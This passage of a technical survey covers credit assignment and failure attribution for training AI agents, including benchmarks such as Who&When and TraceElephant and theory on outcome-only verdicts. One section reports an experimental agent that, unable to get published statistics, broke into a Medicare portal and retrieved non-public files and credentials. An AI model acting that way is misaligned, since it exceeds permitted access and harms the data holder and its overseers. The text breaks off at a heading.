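The test in *My FAULT* uses a model's judgment as the reference instead of reruns. FAULT trains an agent to diagnose its own finished episodes. After each attempt, the agent's model reads the transcript and the verdict and lists the errors it finds, giving each a type, a step and an exact quotation. Software discards any entry whose quotation doesn't appear at that step. The trainer then compares successful and failed attempts at the same tasks to estimate which types of error are associated with failure, and gives those types more weight. It divides a limited penalty among the cited steps according to these weights. Because the weights reflect only associations, a harmless habit that is common in failed attempts would also be penalized.

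A separate language model read 300 failed ALFWorld episodes to test where the penalties fell. In each episode, it marked the earliest step whose correction would most likely have turned failure into success.

| Method | Most penalised step is the judge's step | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| FAULT | 82 of 300 | 0.494 |
| GiGPO | 21 of 300 | 0.303 |
| Random order | about 10 of 300 | 0.266 |

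The last column shows the average of one divided by the rank of the judge's step, where steps are ranked from heaviest penalty to lightest and an error of one step is allowed. The random figure of 10 assumes that failed episodes run to the 30-step limit. GiGPO did little better than chance, and its heaviest penalty usually came several steps after the judge's step. One reason is that it penalises a failed attempt at every state that a successful attempt also reached. When all eight attempts at a task fail, there is no successful attempt to compare them with.

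This comparison is biased toward FAULT, because its penalties and the reference both come from language models that read transcripts, while GiGPO uses only verdicts. Two models may agree because they notice the same kinds of mistake, whether or not those mistakes caused the failure. FAULT's diagnoser learned from the notes of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the judge was a different model, Qwen3.8-Max, so the agreement isn't a model agreeing with itself. But nobody corrected the steps the judge picked and reran the episodes to see whether the outcome changed. In a separate check before reinforcement learning began, the diagnoser came within two steps of the main error identified by its teacher only 48% of the time, short of the researchers' 60% target.

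### Who&When

Most measurements of log readers use Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains 184 logs of agent teams failing to answer questions that need web searches or files. An algorithm assembled the teams behind 126 of the logs, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 logs have 5 to 130 steps each and come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system.

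Three experts labelled the agent and the step responsible for each failure, choosing the earliest error whose correction would have made the attempt succeed. They spent 84 hours labelling, about 27 minutes per log, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. They discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed on one label for each.

Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the labelled step in three ways: by reading the whole log at once, by going through it one step at a time until it found a mistake, and by repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake. The table gives the model's accuracy as a percentage, first when it had the right answer to the original question and then when it didn't.

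| Method | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 54.3 / 51.1 | 12.5 / 13.5 | 55.2 / 53.4 | 5.3 / 3.5 |
| One step at a time | 35.2 / 26.0 | 25.5 / 15.3 | 34.5 / 32.8 | 7.0 / 8.8 |
| Repeated halving | 44.1 / 30.1 | 24.0 / 16.6 | 51.7 / 36.2 | 6.9 / 6.9 |

GPT-4o named the right agent about half the time but rarely the right step. Reading the whole log was the best method for finding the agent and the worst for finding the step. On the short logs, GPT-4o found the step less often with this method than the table's figure for random choice, though that figure may be too high. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) calculates 12.0% for random guessing on the same logs, which would put GPT-4o slightly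 above chance when it reads the whole log.

Accuracy fell as the Magentic-One logs got longer, and it was close to zero for logs of 93 steps or more. But an investigator may not need the exact step, and GPT-4o came within five steps of the labeled one 43% of the time when it read the whole log. The answers were also more useful taken together, because all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall.

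### Specialists and newer models

Models trained for the task do much better. In the published results that Naagarajan and Streif collected, AgenTracer, one such model with 8 billion parameters, found the labelled step in 42.9% of the short logs when it was given the right answer and 37.3% when it wasn't. It found the step in 20.7% of the Magentic-One logs.

General models have since caught up. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest scores, which come from prompting current models without any special training.

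| Model | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 67.9 | 28.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

The best of these models find the labelled step about half the time on the short logs, twice GPT-4o's best rate, and about a third of the time on the longer logs. The percentages come from 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 in the last column is a single log. Who&When has been public since 2025, and Zheng and colleagues didn't test whether the newer models had seen its labels during training.

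Zheng and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether small models contain more information about the failed step than their answers show. They trained a linear classifier, called a *probe*, to pick out the labelled step from a model's internal activations. A model with 7 billion parameters named the step in at most 14% of the short logs when prompted, but a probe on the same model found it in 48%. They conclude that the model's activations contain the answer even when its output doesn't. Strengthening the connection between the parts of the model that attend to the failed step and the parts that write the answer raised the model's score to 30%.

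That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The probe was trained on labelled logs from the same benchmark, while the prompted model was given no labels. The probe could therefore have learned the annotators' habits as well as the causes of failure. For instance, if annotators often choose an early step, a probe that detects early steps will score well. Zheng and colleagues don't compare their probes with a rule that uses position alone.

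### What full logs and reruns add

Who&When records what each agent wrote but omits much of what it read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judge that in at least 21% of Who&When cases a developer couldn't reliably find the responsible step from the log. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures from three systems, including an agent that repairs software. It records every prompt, message and tool result, and includes software for rerunning the episodes.

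An agent that could search the log found the labelled step in 30% of cases when it saw the full log, compared with 17% when it saw only the outputs. Its accuracy at naming the responsible part of the system rose from 54% to 66%. When the agent could also rerun the episode to test its suspicions, its accuracy on steps rose only from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more failures out of 220. Full logs also changed the order of the simpler methods. Reading the whole log at once found the step in 28% of cases, compared with 17% for going step by step.

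These scores can't be compared directly with those on Who&When, because the two benchmarks define the decisive step differently. In the failed payment, Who&When's rule selects the outdated ledger. TraceElephant's rule selects a later step if that step was supposed to catch the error, which here is the skipped check. A reader that named the ledger would therefore be marked correct on Who&When but incorrect on TraceElephant.

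### Rules that read nothing

A high score doesn't prove that a method has interpreted the log correctly. Naagarajan and Streif show this with SILENT-Bench, a collection of failures by customer-service agents that change flight bookings and shop orders. Software judges each attempt by checking the final state of a database, so the researchers could also use this check to look for the decisive step. After each action, they tested whether carrying out the correct actions would still produce the right final state. The decisive step is the first action after which the correct actions would no longer produce that state.

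In most failures, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task could still have been completed. By convention, the step where the agent gave up is then labeled as responsible, and it is nearly always the last one. Always choosing the last step, without reading the log, was therefore right 96% of the time for a small Llama model handling shop orders, 88% for the same model on flight bookings, and 67% for a larger model on flight bookings. GPT-4o read the logs and scored lower than this rule on all three. Very short episodes contribute to these figures, since 14 of the small model's 34 failed flight-booking episodes had only one step.

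Replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of a larger set of 596 failures by the small model. When Naagarajan and Streif kept only failures with a confirmed step, the best positional rule was right 44% of the time, compared with 43% for random guessing. That test covered just 38 failures, but it supports their explanation that the rule's success came from the labelling convention.

Some of the readers' errors also came from not knowing how the steps were labelled. Another model, Mistral-Small-24B, found the labelled step in 41% of the small model's failed flight bookings. Its score rose to 85% when the researchers told it that unfinished tasks are labelled at the point where the agent gives up. Before that, it had mostly been looking for an early cause instead.

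The payment example has the same weakness, because always naming the same step would be right for every failed payment. Under SILENT-Bench's rule, that step is the last one, the submission, because correct actions before the money moves would still get the supplier paid. Under Who&When's rule, it is the first step.

### Which methods survive the correction

Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting *positional lift*, the accuracy of a method minus the accuracy of the best rule that uses only position:

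$$L=\text{accuracy of the method}-\text{accuracy of the best positional rule}.$$

Each rule always names the same position, either the first, middle or last step. The researchers pick the best rule on a random half of the logs and score it on the other half, so that the same data isn't used for both. They repeat this many times, then test whether the lift could be due to chance, adjusting for the number of methods compared.

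They applied this to ten published results on Who&When. The best positional rule was right 15.9% of the time on the short logs and 12.1% on the Magentic-One logs. The table lists each accuracy, then the lift in percentage points. Bold marks results that beat the rule by more than chance would explain.

| Method | Short logs | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | **51.6 (+35.7)** | **27.6 (+15.5)** |
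| AgenTracer | **42.9 (+27.0)** | 20.7 (+8.6) |
| CORRECT | **38.1 (+22.2)** | 17.2 (+5.1) |
| CHIEF | – | **29.3 (+17.2)** |
| Best method in the original Who&When study | 25.4 (+9.5) | 8.6 (−3.4) |

AgenTracer's result on the short logs without the right answer also holds up after the correction, bringing the total to six of the ten results. The original methods' results do not hold up, and on the short logs the best of these methods is right slightly less often than a rule that always names the second step, which is right 26% of the time. The specialist systems still beat that rule easily. Naagarajan and Streif couldn't rerun these systems, so they worked from published totals and couldn't check which logs each system got right. None of the results from the methods they ran themselves on agent logs held up after the correction.

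Zheng and colleagues' scores for current models are also far above those of these rules, though they cover only part of the benchmark and nobody has put them through the same test. The best models seem to extract real information from the logs, but many of the lower scores in this literature seem to be weak evidence that a model can do this.

A method can read episodes correctly and still have zero lift, as Naagarajan and Streif acknowledge. Under Who&When's rule, a method that read failed payments perfectly would always name the right step, but so would a baseline that always names the first step, so the method's lift would be zero. A benchmark needs failures with causes at different steps to distinguish accurate reading from guessing by position.

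### Other agents and other tasks

The figure of 66 in 596 comes from one small model on two kinds of customer-service task. Replay confirmed a decisive step in 36% of that model's failures on flight bookings and 2% on shop orders. The share was zero for a different model on flight bookings. GPT-4.1's share was 63% on a newer set of shop orders and 87% on telephone-support tasks, where failures much more often include an action that can't be undone.

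The share of failures that count as unrecoverable depends as much on the definition of "unrecoverable" as on the agent. Naagarajan and Streif took failed episodes of a coding agent on SWE-bench, inserted the correct repair at each point, and ran the tests. Only 7.6% of the failures contained a step after which the tests could no longer pass. When they checked only whether the repair could still be applied to the files, 52.4% of the failures counted as unrecoverable.

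Errors in long logs from real work remain hard to locate. On TRAIL, a collection of 143 agent logs that average about 32 recorded operations, GPT-4o never named the labelled error exactly and came within two operations of it in 18% of cases. Four out of five of these logs contain more than one labelled error, with an average of four, so the choice of a single target is partly arbitrary. Current models would presumably do better than GPT-4o, which is now old, but accuracy on Who&When falls as logs get longer, which gives some reason for caution about episodes with hundreds of steps.

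These benchmarks also leave out successful episodes. In the payment example, the agent recovers after opening the outdated ledger as often as it fails. A trainer would want to find that mistake in both cases, but a reader's score on failed payments doesn't measure how well it would notice the mistake when the supplier got the money.

### Does finding the right step improve training?

The studies of C3 and FAULT both report better credit and better agents, but neither isolates the effect of better credit on the agents' performance.

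When Chen, Sun and colleagues used C3 to train the team of two, it solved 82.8% of a set of competition problems, averaged over five training runs. The team solved 74.5% with a method that gives every message the same credit, and 69.3% with MAPPO, a multi-agent form of PPO with a critic. All three methods used eight attempts per problem, but C3 arranged them as two plans with four solutions each, while the others ran eight independent attempts. MAPPO's critic rates the situation before a message, unlike the critic that scored 0.29 against reruns, which rated individual messages. These results are for responses limited to 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 and a different mix of tests, C3 improved on the untrained model by an average of 2.3 points and MAPPO improved on it by 1.2, with only one training run each.

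FAULT's success is even harder to attribute to localisation. On ALFWorld it reached 91.0%, compared with 80.6% for GiGPO and 71.6% for GRPO from the same starting model. But it also drew a usable signal from 95% of groups of attempts, compared with 72% for GiGPO and 41% for GRPO, because its penalties can differ even when all the verdicts are the same. More signal could explain the gain even if much of the credit went to the wrong steps. Keeping the penalty strength constant, instead of raising and then lowering it during training, cut the success rate to 79.1%, although the penalties still went to the diagnosed steps. The variants in *My FAULT* came from different training runs and often changed several things at once, and the paper cautions that they don't isolate localisation. On short search tasks, FAULT did slightly worse than both GRPO and GiGPO from the same start.

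Experiments that change only how credit is assigned are better evidence. ProVer did no better than GRPO when it tested random segments, GACA did worse when the researchers shuffled its scores among the steps, and VinePPO improved with more branches. So the placement and precision of credit seem to matter, at least in simulated tasks and mathematics. These experiments don't show how much a ten-point gain on Who&When would improve training.

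Accurately identifying the responsible step might not help training at all. Suppose an agent making payments must choose between two ledgers that look identical, so it can't learn to pick the current one. A reader that blames the choice of ledger for every failed payment would get a perfect score by Who&When's rule. But if a trainer put the whole penalty on that step, the agent would learn nothing and keep failing 10% of the time. With GRPO's uniform credit, which identifies no step, the same agent would gradually learn to run a check that catches the wrong ledger.

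## How much a single final verdict can reveal

However well a method reads the transcript, a pass-or-fail verdict adds at most one bit of information to it. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, and a verdict that is easier to predict carries less. If the chance of success is $p$, a verdict carries on average

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. In the payment example, $p=0.9$ and the average is 0.47 bits. If an auditor examines only one payment in ten, it falls to 0.047 bits per payment.

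If an agent fails in 10% of episodes, a failure is more informative than a success because it is rarer. But by Bayes' rule, seeing a failure can make any explanation at most ten times as likely. If an investigator starts out thinking that each of a hundred steps is equally likely to contain the fault, then after one failure no step can have more than a 10% probability. If the same step is at fault in every episode, identifying it takes $\log_2 100 = 6.6$ bits. Each verdict provides at most 0.47 bits, so the investigator needs at least 15 verdicts.

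These are minimums. The number of episodes a trainer needs in practice depends mostly on how the steps combine into a verdict and how much of that the trainer can assume in advance.

### One score or one label per episode

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, assume that an episode's score is the sum of hidden rewards for its steps. The numbers of states and actions are finite, and the learner sees which ones occurred. If $n(s,a)$ counts how often the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, and $r(s,a)$ is the unknown average reward for doing so, each episode provides one equation:

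$$\text{score} = \sum_{s,a} n(s,a)\,r(s,a) + \text{noise}.$$

Least squares can estimate the unknown rewards from many episodes with different counts, although one episode gives only one equation. The learner also has to try actions whose rewards are still uncertain. If it knows how the environment responds to actions, its total shortfall from the best policy over $K$ episodes grows roughly as $SAH\sqrt K$, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, so the average shortfall per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples. Efroni and colleagues warn that REINFORCE has no such guarantee, and that it can need exponentially more episodes as $H$ grows when good behaviour is hard to discover.

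In the payment example, suppose the learner assumes that skipping the check lowers the score by the same amount whichever ledger was opened. Least squares then gives a predicted score of 1.1, minus 0.5 for opening the outdated ledger and minus 0.2 for skipping the check. Every prediction is wrong (the failed payment gets 0.4), and opening the outdated ledger gets more than twice as much blame as skipping the check. But opening the current ledger and running the check, which always succeeds, still has the highest predicted score.

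Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, replace the score with a pass-or-fail label. They assume that the learner has a list of numerical features $\phi(\tau)$ for every episode $\tau$, and that for some unknown weights $w$ of limited size

$$P(\text{success}\mid\tau)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot\phi(\tau)}}.$$

The number of states is again finite, and the shortfall grows with the square root of the number of episodes. This model can describe the payment closely. If $w\cdot\phi$ starts at 15 and drops by 10 for the outdated ledger and by another 10 for the skipped check, the success rate is below 1% when both errors occur and above 99% otherwise. But the guarantee weakens when success or failure is nearly certain, because changes in $w\cdot\phi$ then hardly affect the labels. It also requires that someone listed the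 ledger's age among the features.

### When step rewards add little

The next results allow far more states, provided that the training data cover the behaviour the trainer wants. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, measure coverage with the ratio

$$C=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\text{data}}(s,a)},$$

where $d_h(s,a)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and $\pi$ is the new policy. For example, suppose the data come from an agent that made a hundred even choices between two layouts, and the new policy always picks the first. If the state doesn't record earlier choices, $C$ is 2. The same ratio for whole episodes is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

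Jia and colleagues prove that the smaller ratio is enough when the verdict is a sum of step rewards. They fit step rewards to the totals by least squares and then use them as if someone had observed them. With totals between 0 and 1 and $n$ episodes, the estimated average result of the new policy is off by at most about

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(M/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$, where $M$ is the number of candidate reward functions. Outcome supervision therefore costs at most a polynomial factor in $H$ more than process supervision.

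The argument works because different histories can lead to the same state. Given that state, the past and future are independent, so errors in the fitted rewards can't cancel in every combination of the two. A fit that is accurate on whole episodes therefore stays accurate when a new policy combines familiar pasts and futures in new ways.

Jia and colleagues also show that a trainer who can run continuations may use the advantages of any policy $\mu$ as step rewards. Under a new policy $\pi$, these rewards sum on average to $J(\pi)-J(\mu)$, where $J$ is a policy's average verdict. Since $J(\mu)$ is fixed, maximising the average sum also maximises the average verdict. Using action values as step rewards doesn't guarantee this.

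Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out how much more data is needed when episodes are collected in advance and only their totals are observed. With step rewards between 0 and 1 and good coverage, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best total takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The known lower limit with observed step rewards is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. The fourth power arises because losing no more than $\varepsilon$ over $H$ steps requires measuring each step's effect to within about $\varepsilon/H$, while the total can vary by about $H$ for other reasons. Averaging $n$ episodes divides that noise by $\sqrt n$, so $n$ must be about $(H^2/\varepsilon)^2$. If the total and $\varepsilon$ are measured on a scale from 0 to 1, like a success rate, the requirement is $H^2/\varepsilon^2$, so episodes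 with ten times as many steps need a hundred times as much data.

### When the cost becomes exponential

Many tasks succeed only if every step is right, so the verdict is a product of the step outcomes rather than a sum. Ren and Xie consider a task that works like a combination lock, with two actions at each of $H$ steps and only one sequence that succeeds. An agent that chooses at random succeeds on average once in $2^H$ episodes, although $C$ is only 2. Coming within 1/8 of the best success rate takes at least $2^{H-2}$ episodes, which is 262,144 for 20 steps. If someone labelled each step right or wrong, one episode would reveal the whole combination.

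This is consistent with the theorem about sums. If the state also records whether any earlier step was wrong, the verdict changes from a product to a sum, with one reward at the end for a flawless episode. But the random agent almost never reaches the last step without a mistake, so coverage becomes exponentially worse, with $C$ rising from 2 to $2^H$.

The number of episodes an agent needs can grow exponentially even when each episode is short. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs two-step tasks whose rewards depend on $d$ unknown parameters. An agent that sees both rewards needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, but one that sees only their sum needs a number that grows exponentially with $d$. This is because the task becomes as hard as a known search problem in which nearly all actions earn the same reward and reveal almost nothing.

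The same paper proves that if a single data set could cover every policy under consideration, agents collecting their own data need only about $H$ times as many episodes without step rewards as with them. The two-step tasks have too many different actions for one data set to cover. In those tasks, a learner that sees each step's reward can generalise from a few actions to the rest, which it can't do from the sum alone.

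### The critical horizon

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, asks how far a step can be from the verdict before its effect is undetectable. The paper treats factory lines and chains of reasoning alike, and sorts the state of the work after each step into grades.

Take two grades, sound and faulty, and suppose each later step changes the grade with probability $q$. If the work is sound with probability $x$ now, after the next step it is sound with probability

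$$(1-q)x+q(1-x)=q+(1-2q)x.$$

Suppose doing step $t$ well instead of badly raises $x$ by $D$. After $k$ more steps, the difference is $(1-2q)^kD$. The number of verdicts needed to detect a difference grows as one over its square, so each later step multiplies the number needed by $1/\eta$, where $\eta=(1-2q)^2$.

Emadi proves a general version for any number of grades. The signal $\Delta^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the grades that follow the two versions of step $t$, a standard measure of how easily samples can tell two distributions apart. If each later step preserves at most a fraction $\eta$ of it, a test with total error probability $\epsilon$ needs

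$$n\ge\frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{k}\Delta^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k\lesssim\frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}.$$

The second expression is the *critical horizon*. With 10,000 outcomes, a signal of 0.2 and $\eta=0.85$, it is $\ln 2000/\ln(1/0.85)$, or about 47 steps. With $\eta=0.90$, it is about 72. In the two-grade case, a later step changes the grade 3.9% of the time at $\eta=0.85$ and 2.6% of the time at $\eta=0.90$. At $\eta=0.85$, doubling the number of outcomes extends the horizon by only about four steps.

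Emadi applies these figures to a factory line with 50 stages and concludes that the line needs an intermediate inspection in the first case and can rely on the final test in the second. The formula supports the first conclusion better than the second, because a step's effect can't be detected beyond the horizon but may also go undetected within it.

The result is weaker for agents than it looks, because signal fades only at steps that can change the grade, and many steps cannot. If the agent inserts a hundred formatting steps after opening the outdated ledger, the bank details stay wrong and $\eta$ is 1 at each of those steps. Only the check, which repairs the details half the time, weakens the link between the ledger and the verdict.

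Steps beyond the horizon also have little effect on the success rate. With 10,000 outcomes, a step at the horizon can change the rate by at most half a percentage point. When $\eta=0.85$, this limit shrinks by about 8% for each step further back, so all the steps beyond the horizon together can change the rate by at most about six points. A trainer can therefore do fairly well without evaluating any of them.

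The bound also covers only tests that compare verdicts and ignore the transcripts. If the grades are visible in the transcripts, a trainer can count how often step $t$ leaves the work faulty and how often later steps repair it, and needs verdicts only to learn which final grade passes. Neither task takes exponentially many episodes. But real transcripts aren't labelled with grades, so the trainer's model has to learn to recognise them.

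Emadi argues that the theorem of Jia and colleagues doesn't apply here because coverage gets exponentially worse with length. Coverage does get exponentially worse in the combination lock, but not in the two-grade chain. With $q=3.9\%$, each grade occurs at least 3.9% of the time after every step, so the coverage ratio for grades never exceeds 26. Both theorems hold in the chain because one is about finding a good policy and the other is about detecting the effect of one early step.

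Emadi also suggests that critics give nearly constant predictions for early steps because the verdicts contain no better information. In the VinePPO experiments, though, nine fresh continuations often revealed differences between steps that the critic had missed, so the verdicts still carried information about those steps.

### Correlated attempts

Running more attempts at the same task helps less if their results are correlated. If any two verdicts have correlation $\rho$ and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $W$ verdicts has variance

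$$\frac{\sigma^2}{W}\big(1+(W-1)\rho\big), \qquad\text{equivalent to}\qquad W_{\text{eff}}=\frac{W}{1+(W-1)\rho}$$

independent attempts. This number never exceeds $1/\rho$. With $\rho=0.2$, ten attempts are worth 3.6 independent ones and 500 are worth 5. Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49 between language-model solutions to school mathematics problems, which caps the benefit at about two. Even a fivefold gain extends the horizon by only about ten steps at $\eta=0.85$.

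Whether the cap matters depends on what the trainer wants to estimate. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 85% of the time and the other half 15% of the time, and attempts at any given problem are independent. Across all problems, the outcomes of two attempts at the same problem have a correlation of 0.49. A hundred attempts at one problem therefore give little information about the average success rate over all problems, but they measure the success rate on that problem to within about four percentage points.

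A trainer who compares actions from a saved state wants the second kind of estimate. The cap is therefore a good reason to collect more tasks, but it doesn't limit branching if the trainer restores the state fully and samples each continuation independently.

### Where to put checkpoints

A *checkpoint* is a judgement of the work partway through, such as a test run in the middle of a software repair. With checkpoints, a step's effect has to last only until the next one. The hardest step to evaluate is the one at the start of the longest gap, so if the signal fades at the same rate everywhere, even spacing is best. With even spacing, $m$ checkpoints in $H$ steps leave a longest gap of $H/(m+1)$, rounded up.

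The table applies Emadi's bound to a 100-step episode with $\eta=0.85$ and $\Delta^2=0.2$, leaving out the factor $(1-\epsilon)^2$. The last column counts each checkpoint and each final verdict as one judgement.

| Checkpoints | Longest gap | Minimum episodes | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 57 million | 57 million |
| 1 | 50 | 16,900 | 33,800 |
| 3 | 25 | 290 | 1,160 |
| 9 | 10 | 25 | 250 |

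If some steps lose more signal than others, Emadi measures distance by summing $\ln(1/\eta_t)$ over the steps and places each checkpoint as late as possible without letting the total exceed $\ln(n\Delta^2)$. Checkpoints then cluster where the signal fades fastest. In simulated 20-step chains with three checkpoints and equal fading, even spacing reduced worst-case error by 40–47% compared with other schedules.

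This adds a rule for spacing subgoals to Newell's old advice about them, but it assumes that someone can judge unfinished work. For example, a person who inspects the formatted payment order will catch the wrong bank details only if they have the correct ones to compare them with.

### Which premises agent episodes meet

The table sets out what each theorem assumes and how the number of episodes grows.

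| Result | Verdict | Other premises | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues | Sum of step rewards | Finite states, active exploration | Polynomial |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Logistic in listed features | Finite states, active exploration | Polynomial |
| Jia and colleagues | Sum of step rewards | Good coverage of states and actions | Polynomial |
| Chen and colleagues, two-step tasks | Sum of step rewards | Too many actions to cover | Exponential in the number of reward parameters |
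| Ren and Xie, combination lock | Product of step results | Good coverage of single steps only | Exponential in the number of steps |
| Emadi | Depends on the final grade | Fading signal, tests that use only verdicts | Exponential in the distance from the verdict |

An agent's state includes its whole transcript, so a verdict that depends on the transcript can always be written as a sum of per-step rewards, with the entire reward on the last step. For the same reason, two different histories never lead to the same state. The coverage ratio for steps therefore equals the ratio for whole episodes, which can reach $10^{30}$. The finite-state guarantees also become useless, because the number of possible transcripts is enormous.

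Trained agents don't choose at random, which helps a great deal. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability $p$ and the environment adds no randomness. A policy that reproduced only its successful episodes, in the same proportions, would produce each of them $1/p$ times as often, so the coverage ratio is $1/p$ whatever the length of the episode. An agent that makes the right choice 99% of the time at each of a hundred steps succeeds in 37% of episodes, which gives a ratio of 2.7, compared with $2^{100}$ for a random agent facing a hundred-step combination lock.

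The starting success rate matters more for coverage than episode length, which fits the practice of starting reinforcement learning with a model that already succeeds sometimes. Coverage remains poor for anything the agent never tries. If it never telephones suppliers, no number of verdicts will show whether a call would have helped. Good coverage isn't enough by itself either, since the trainer's model must still generalise correctly from the transcripts it is given.

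### A good policy without a culprit

Finding a good policy requires less information than identifying the faulty step. REINFORCE and plain imitation can both find one without identifying that step. If a trainer has the agent imitate its successful payments, the new policy still opens the outdated ledger 11% of the time, but it always runs the check afterward, and every payment succeeds.

Sometimes the fault can't be identified from the verdicts. Suppose the agent always runs the check after opening the current ledger and always skips it after opening the outdated one. It succeeds 80% of the time, and imitating the successes again produces a perfect policy. But the verdicts fit three explanations equally well: the outdated ledger alone causes the failures, the skipped check alone causes them, or the payment fails only when both occur. As with Zhang's two payment routes, more episodes from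 the same policy wouldn't separate these explanations, but reruns would. Two are enough here, one with the outdated ledger and the check, and one with the current ledger and no check.

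## When the verdict comes weeks or months later

The bounds on how many verdicts a trainer needs don't depend on how long each one takes to arrive, but a verdict that takes weeks is harder to use.

In June 2026, OpenAI was testing and training an experimental model internally on research questions. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia, according to the company's statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI wanted the agent to use published statistics. When the agent had trouble getting them, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and opened both public and non-public files, as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

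This happened on 18 June in the United States, which was early on 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of runs. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency on 10 September. The developer had its verdict within 54 days, and the victim was told after 83.

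Suppose a run like this had earned a reward of 1 when it finished, because its answer was correct. The update would have made every step more likely, including the break-in. A trainer who learned about the break-in eight weeks later couldn't simply subtract that update, because it would already have changed the policy that produced all the later training episodes.

Late verdicts can also change. OpenAI reported no evidence in its email of 10 September that the agent had accessed credentials, but the statement IT-Online quoted later that month listed credentials among what the agent had retrieved. Finding such episodes is also expensive. OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The search goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits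 Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

### Old episodes and a new policy

REINFORCE averages over episodes that the current policy produced. If an older policy produced them, the trainer can correct the average with *importance ratios*, which compare the probability of each action under the two policies:

$$w_t=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \mathbb E_{\text{new}}[f(\tau)]=\mathbb E_{\text{old}}\Big[f(\tau)\prod_{t=1}^{T}w_t\Big].$$

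Here $f$ is anything the trainer wants to average, such as the verdict or the gradient. The environment's probabilities cancel, as they do in the policy gradient, but only if the environment still responds as it did before. If a bank has changed its rules since the payment, for example, the ratio can't correct for that. The old policy must also have taken every action that the new one might take, and the trainer needs a record of the old policy's probabilities.

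Suppose the agent in the payment example ran the check 50% of the time when it made the payments, but runs it 90% of the time when the verdicts arrive. The ratio is $0.9/0.5=1.8$ for episodes with the check and $0.1/0.5=0.2$ for those without. The failures were 10% of the old episodes, all without the check, so weighting them by 0.2 gives a failure rate of 2% and the correct new success rate of 98%.

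Leaving out the ratios can reverse the update. If one weight sets the log-odds of running the check after either ledger, its true gradient is now $0.9\times0.1\times(1-0.8)=0.018$. With the old episodes, raw verdicts and no ratios, the average update is

$$0.5\times1\times0.1+0.5\times0.8\times(-0.9)=-0.31,$$

so the agent learns to check less often. The update amounts to imitating the old successes, and the agent ran the check in only 56% of those. Subtracting the old average verdict of 0.9 gives +0.05, which has the right sign but is almost three times too large. With old episodes, a baseline changes the average update unless the trainer also applies the ratios.

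The correction works well when only one choice has changed, but when many have, it multiplies their ratios together. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new one prefers the first. The table shows the median product of the ratios over 100 steps and roughly how many fresh episodes 1,000 old ones are worth, calculated as 1,000 divided by the average of the squared product.

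| New probability of the first action | Median product, 100 steps | Worth of 1,000 old episodes, 10 steps | Worth of 1,000 old episodes, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.98 | 996 | 961 |
| 55% | 0.61 | 905 | 370 |
| 60% | 0.13 | 676 | 20 |
| 70% | 0.0002 | 227 | less than 1 |

The average product is always 1, but at 60% most episodes get a weight far below 1 and a few get enormous weights. An episode in which the agent took the first action every time would have a weight of $1.2^{100}$, or about 83 million. One in which it took the second action every time would have a weight of $0.8^{100}$, or about two ten-billionths. The correction is still unbiased, but a handful of episodes determine the result.

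Only steps where the policy has changed contribute, so a hundred formatting steps on which it hasn't changed have no effect. But retraining a language model slightly shifts the probabilities of many tokens, and a long episode contains tens of thousands of tokens.

### What capping and per-step ratios cost

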